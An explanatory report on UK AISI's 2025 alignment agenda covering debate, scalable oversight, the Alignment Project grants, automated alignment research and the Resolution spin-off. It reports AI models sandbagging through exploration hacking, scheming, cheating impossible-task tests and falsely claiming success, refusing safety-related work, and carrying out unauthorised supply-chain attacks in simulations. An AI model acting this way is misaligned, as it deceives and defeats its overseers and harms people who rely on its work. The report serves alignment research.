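The May 2025 agenda describes three ways to get better evidence, including sandwiching, in which a less expert person works with a model and researchers compare the result with an expert's answer. The experiments with an information gap are similar, since somebody knows the right answer but the judge does not. UK AISI warned that tasks people can check may be unusually easy for alignment methods, so methods that succeed on them could still fail elsewhere.

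Researchers can also test the assumptions behind a theory. They could change the probabilities of subclaims slightly and see whether people or models reach a different conclusion. This would directly measure how stable the conclusions are, without requiring a superhuman model. It seems like the most useful next experiment because so much of the theory depends on that stability.

In the team's third approach, one group trains bad goals into a model and another group tries to remove them without knowing how the first group did it. The exploration-hacking experiments by Jang and colleagues were similar but used ordinary reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether debate would work.

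To test prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the two models different jobs and taking Bob's probabilities from those a language model assigns to its possible answers. They would update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faced an opponent who had adapted to her. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, their central empirical question was still how to turn the theory into practical training experiments.

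### Can people oversee a superintelligence at all?

In *Transcript*, the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) wrote up a 90-minute debate in August 2026 between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for many years. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or any much like them, probably couldn't align a superintelligence. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed. They then discussed the plans of Resolution, Irving's new organisation, followed by scalable oversight.

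Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he is not confident in existing methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that nobody could currently prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would keep working for superintelligent models. He thought AI companies' mixture of character training, oversight and monitoring could succeed, but saw no strong argument that it would.

He used Go as an example of how oversight can fail. A model trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, then loses badly to a strong player. Training against a human judge could fail in the same way once the model has learned the judge's weaknesses well enough.

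Irving hopes that a model which starts out close enough to good behaviour will help train itself and its successors in the right direction. He thinks a model that starts too far away could get steadily worse. He also thinks some training methods may have no good end point, in which case a good start would not help.

### Progress on the open problems

The agenda lists seven empirical and seven theoretical problems that arise from the debate work. Among the empirical problems, exploration hacking has seen the clearest progress. Jang and colleagues built the kind of test models the team had asked for. The team also wanted to measure how much reward a model was giving up, which is harder.

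The other empirical problems are to find out whether debate and unexploitable search work in practice, whether debate's arguments are stable, whether obfuscated arguments actually appear, and how people should judge subclaims.

Researchers have made more progress on the theoretical problems. The proof for prover-estimator debate was unpublished when the agenda came out, but researchers can now read and criticise it. The team had hoped to relax the requirement that Alice judge probabilities accurately, but the published proof still assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim and find Bob's largest error.

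The voting method partly solves another problem, which is to find theorems that turn unstable arguments into stable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed that their definition of stability matches fractional block sensitivity, an existing measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can change its output. Mathematicians who already study that measure could work on stability without first learning about AI debate.

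The team has stated the problems of systematic human error and unexploitable search more precisely, but has not yet developed protocols with strong guarantees for them. The remaining theoretical problems are to define honesty, account for deliberate mistakes, and use learning theory to find the inputs on which a model would behave badly.

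## What came of the call for researchers and money?

The agenda closed by inviting machine-learning researchers, complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists to get in touch with UK AISI, along with people who could build datasets or run experiments on human participants. Most such people had never worked on alignment, but the team thought they could start because most of its open problems can be understood without the rest of the debate argument. It estimated that there was work for ten times as many theorists.

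At first the team had little money to attract researchers. The institute's open scheme in May 2025 was the Challenge Fund, which paid £50,000 to £200,000 per project, normally in monthly arrears, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The fund covered AI security in general, including cyberattacks and misuse, so a complexity theorist proposing work on debate would have competed with applicants working on power grid security.

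### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, within three months of the agenda, the UK government announced a dedicated fund of over £15 million, the Alignment Project, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic body Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors would consider start-ups working on alignment. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the alignment team also offered each project one of its own researchers to try ideas out on.

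In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million, and Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute also joined. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27 million. Former members of the team later called it a £30 million project, probably rounding up the same sum.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applicants. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some of the funding came through partners' own programmes. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that two of its fellows,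 Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, received their grants from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme.

These numbers support half of the team's claim about theorists, which is that plenty of people outside the field will work on alignment if someone pays them and tells them what the problems are. The numbers don't show whether those people can solve the problems, and the first projects had been running for less than a year by December 2026.

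In February the government promised a second round of the fund for the summer of 2026, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect it. UK AISI later replaced this promise with a notice saying that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The notice gave no reason, but said the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### How far the money reached beyond debate

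The fund's research areas include information theory, cryptography, computational complexity, economics, game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory and cognitive science, according to My Research Connect's grant listing, *AISI Alignment Project*. The fund also accepts work on control, which the May agenda had left to other teams.

The Alignment Project told applicants that it had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community underrates. It also admitted that many of its alignment questions centre on debate and other kinds of scalable oversight because its own staff had worked on them. Some questions come straight from the agenda. UK AISI asked for a dataset that would show whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice, and the fund invited complexity theorists to reduce the enormous amount of computation that the proof allows Bob, the estimator.

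Other areas would matter even if debate failed. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* is about how to train models on human judgements when the judges have biases, moral blind spots and limited attention. Every company that trains models on human ratings has this problem. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is about models that do well on their training objective and then act unsafely in other situations.

The three grants that UK AISI chose to describe are not debate projects, but each bears on a gap in the debate argument.

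LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it. The May agenda had named Scientist AI as another programme with roughly the same target, honesty. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board. UK AISI said that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but did not mention in its announcement how it handled Bengio's two roles.

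The economists Dirk Bergemann, of Yale, and Stephen Morris, of MIT, are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour. One of their topics is what an AI system should remember and what its designers should make it forget. Economists have had little reason to study this because people can't be made to forget on demand. Debate theorists can use this work because cross-examination depends on a debater not seeing the rest of the debate.

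At Stanford, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training. Training can have many possible solutions, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Their optimiser is designed to sample solutions from a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this lets them steer training towards safer ones. The work is closely related to the first claim in the debate safety case, that training has reached the right end point. It is still some way from establishing that claim for debate, which trains two players against each other, so each player's best move changes as the other learns.

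### What outsiders thought

The most useful early response came from the commenter under the agenda who doubted debate but liked the problems it had produced. The commenter sorted them into theorems about particular debate protocols, which matter only if debate works, and attempts to make vague concepts precise, which could help anyone. Someone replying for the team agreed that results should not all depend on debate. They added that writing the safety case had persuaded them that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than it had seemed, which they found encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable.

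An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the fund's agenda surprisingly theoretical and broad. Its author was less impressed by the original £15 million, and presumed it was less than the funder Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year.

By December 2025 the approach had an entry, titled "asymptotic guarantees", in Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The reviewers estimated that the equivalent of five to ten full-time people worked on it, and listed AISI as the only funder. Three of the four outputs they listed came from the team. They referred readers looking for criticism to the problems described in the team's own agenda.

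The entry is limited evidence, because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, said its staff were not specialists in most of the topics, and finished before the fund awarded its first grants. Still, it suggests that the agenda attracted few outside contributors and little detailed opposition in its first seven months. In a separate entry on debate, the reviewers call the benefits that debate aims for necessary but probably not sufficient for safe AGI, which is close to the team's own view of honesty.

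### Handing the research to AI

The agenda also proposed using AI systems to address the shortage of researchers. In late 2024 Google said that AI wrote about a quarter of its new code, and the team expected AI to do much of the work of aligning later systems. The team wanted a safety case sketch for this too, and a map of which alignment problems people could safely hand over to AI. By May 2025 it had published one study of the question, on automating interpretability.

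A year later the team sounded much more worried in a new paper. Bowkis and colleagues, including Pfau and Irving, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the evidence looks good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

Every assessment in that chain has to be correct. If, for example, each one had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be about 40%.

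The paper is about research that looks convincing but is wrong. It assumes that the agents are not sabotaging anything, and it sets aside the case where the research fails and everybody knows it. Proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment is a "crisp" task, because experts can agree on whether the result is right. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a superintelligent one is a "fuzzy" task, and people may be systematically bad at it. Alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely measure how a powerful system behaves when it could do serious harm.

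Human scientists are bad at fuzzy tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 changed their minds. That delay did little harm, but developers who wrongly believe that a superintelligent system is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

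Current models already make the kind of mistake that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Faced with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors today, but others are so strange that nobody would look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the filename could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

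*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team, also argues that AI agents may make models more powerful faster than they make them safe, even if the agents do both capabilities and alignment research well. A researcher trying to make a model more capable can train it, look at its score and try again. For many alignment questions, there is no equally safe way to test whether an idea worked.

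### Are these worries overstated?

One reader of Bowkis and colleagues thought they had focused on the wrong danger. The reader argued that people usually trust delegated work less than their own, so researchers who know that AI-written papers contain mistakes, but can't tell where, will discount all of them. A million such papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. On this view, automation would mostly be less useful than hoped, but it wouldn't mislead anyone.

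This fairly describes how careful researchers behave, but it is less reassuring about a company that wants to release a product and has a million papers that support doing so. Trusting each paper a little less also works best when the papers' errors are unrelated, and it doesn't help much if they all share one false assumption.

Another reader, who tests robots and other physical AI systems, argued that some supposedly fuzzy tasks can become measurable. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, record which ones they have tested, and keep searching for kinds they missed. This would make the unsolvable part of the problem smaller, but the reader conceded that it would not show whether a test is relevant to alignment, or help with evidence whose errors are related.

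The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about experimental work, because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Anthropic acted on a similar distinction when it had AI agents work on alignment failures that already have public benchmarks, such as deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. It cited Bowkis and colleagues as a reason to prefer tasks where an objective score replaces a fallible human judge. This seems a sensible place to start, but it leaves out scalable oversight, which Anthropic calls hard to supervise and which was at the centre of the May 2025 agenda.

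### Resolution

In 2026 several of the people behind the agenda left to start their own organisation. Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of AISI founded Resolution, originally called Sequent, with Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus. Timaeus works on alignment using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. More researchers from both groups joined them. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley and plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

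In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for leaving and said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called AISI his favourite job so far and stayed on as an adviser. By then, alignment took up only about a fifth of his technical advising there. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, but he now calls that "a bad take".

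The new organisation, Resolution, is well funded by the standards of the field, with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The base grant alone is roughly three times the Alignment Project's total. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

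Resolution kept the agenda's main technical ideas. It still works on debate and other forms of scalable oversight, and still seeks asymptotic guarantees. Its founders plan to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, then bring real training closer to those assumptions, even if it never satisfies them exactly. They don't expect to prove the guarantees for neural networks.

Debate is now one of several bets, however. The others may include learning theory, game theory, estimating the probability of rare behaviour, and studying the "personas" that models adopt. Irving wrote that none of the bets is very likely to work alone. The founders hope that partial successes will combine. For example, developers might use learning theory to find when in training they can best influence a model, and then use scalable oversight to work out what to influence it towards.

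The larger change is that Resolution wants specialists in the same building, whereas the May 2025 plan relied on them working in parallel around the world. Resolution's founders reason that if separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have time for only a handful of exchanges.

Each plan suits different problems. A mathematician in another country can improve a theorem about stability without talking to anyone at AISI. But whoever proves that debate has an honest equilibrium needs to hear from the people who study whether training can reach it, and a grant programme with one round of funding is a slow way to put them in touch.

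Resolution also spends money on automation where the agenda would have spent it on recruiting people. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who need a lot of mentoring, and its founders admit that competing for experienced staff may leave younger researchers with fewer opportunities. A small part of the grant will go to outside researchers and shared infrastructure.

Irving and Pfau bet on automated research months after publishing a paper on how it could go disastrously wrong. Resolution cites the paper and says it is not confident that automation will work in time. Its founders argue that theory gives them a second check on AI-generated ideas, which have to survive an attempted proof as well as an experiment. They also say AI systems have become much better at both, and point to improved coding agents and to a frontier model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem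 in geometry.

Two filters should catch more errors than one, but they work best on clearly defined tasks. Somebody still has to decide which theorems are worth proving and what they imply about a real system. Resolution wants experienced people to make those decisions for now, and hopes to teach models the same judgement by recording how the experts decide.

*Richard Ngo's Shortform* raises another objection. Ngo, an AI researcher, fears that Resolution will speed up the technology it is trying to make safe, because an AI system that can do alignment research is very similar to one that can make AI more powerful. He wrote this after Resolution withdrew a job offer to him over concerns that his public political views would put off other recruits. He also said he had shared his worry during the hiring process but had not pressed the founders on how they planned to avoid the problem. His worry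 still deserves an answer. Resolution says it will check research for dangerous uses before publishing it. That limits what outsiders learn but doesn't stop an AI company from copying the general method.

### Alignment at AISI after the departures

AISI still has 60 grants to manage to completion, and it has lost some of the people who had promised to advise the grantees. In his farewell post, Irving encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his job.

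The institute also continues to test whether other people's models behave as intended, work that began before the founders of Resolution left. Souly and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research and confirmed none, but they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety-related work. A refusal is much easier to notice than a planted bug, but a model that often refuses would still be a poor assistant for the automated research that both AISI and Resolution have in mind.

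In September 2026 UK AISI published a more troubling result from its Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Developers can use tests like this to find problems in a particular model before it causes harm, but the tests don't provide the training guarantee that the Alignment Team sought in its May 2025 agenda.
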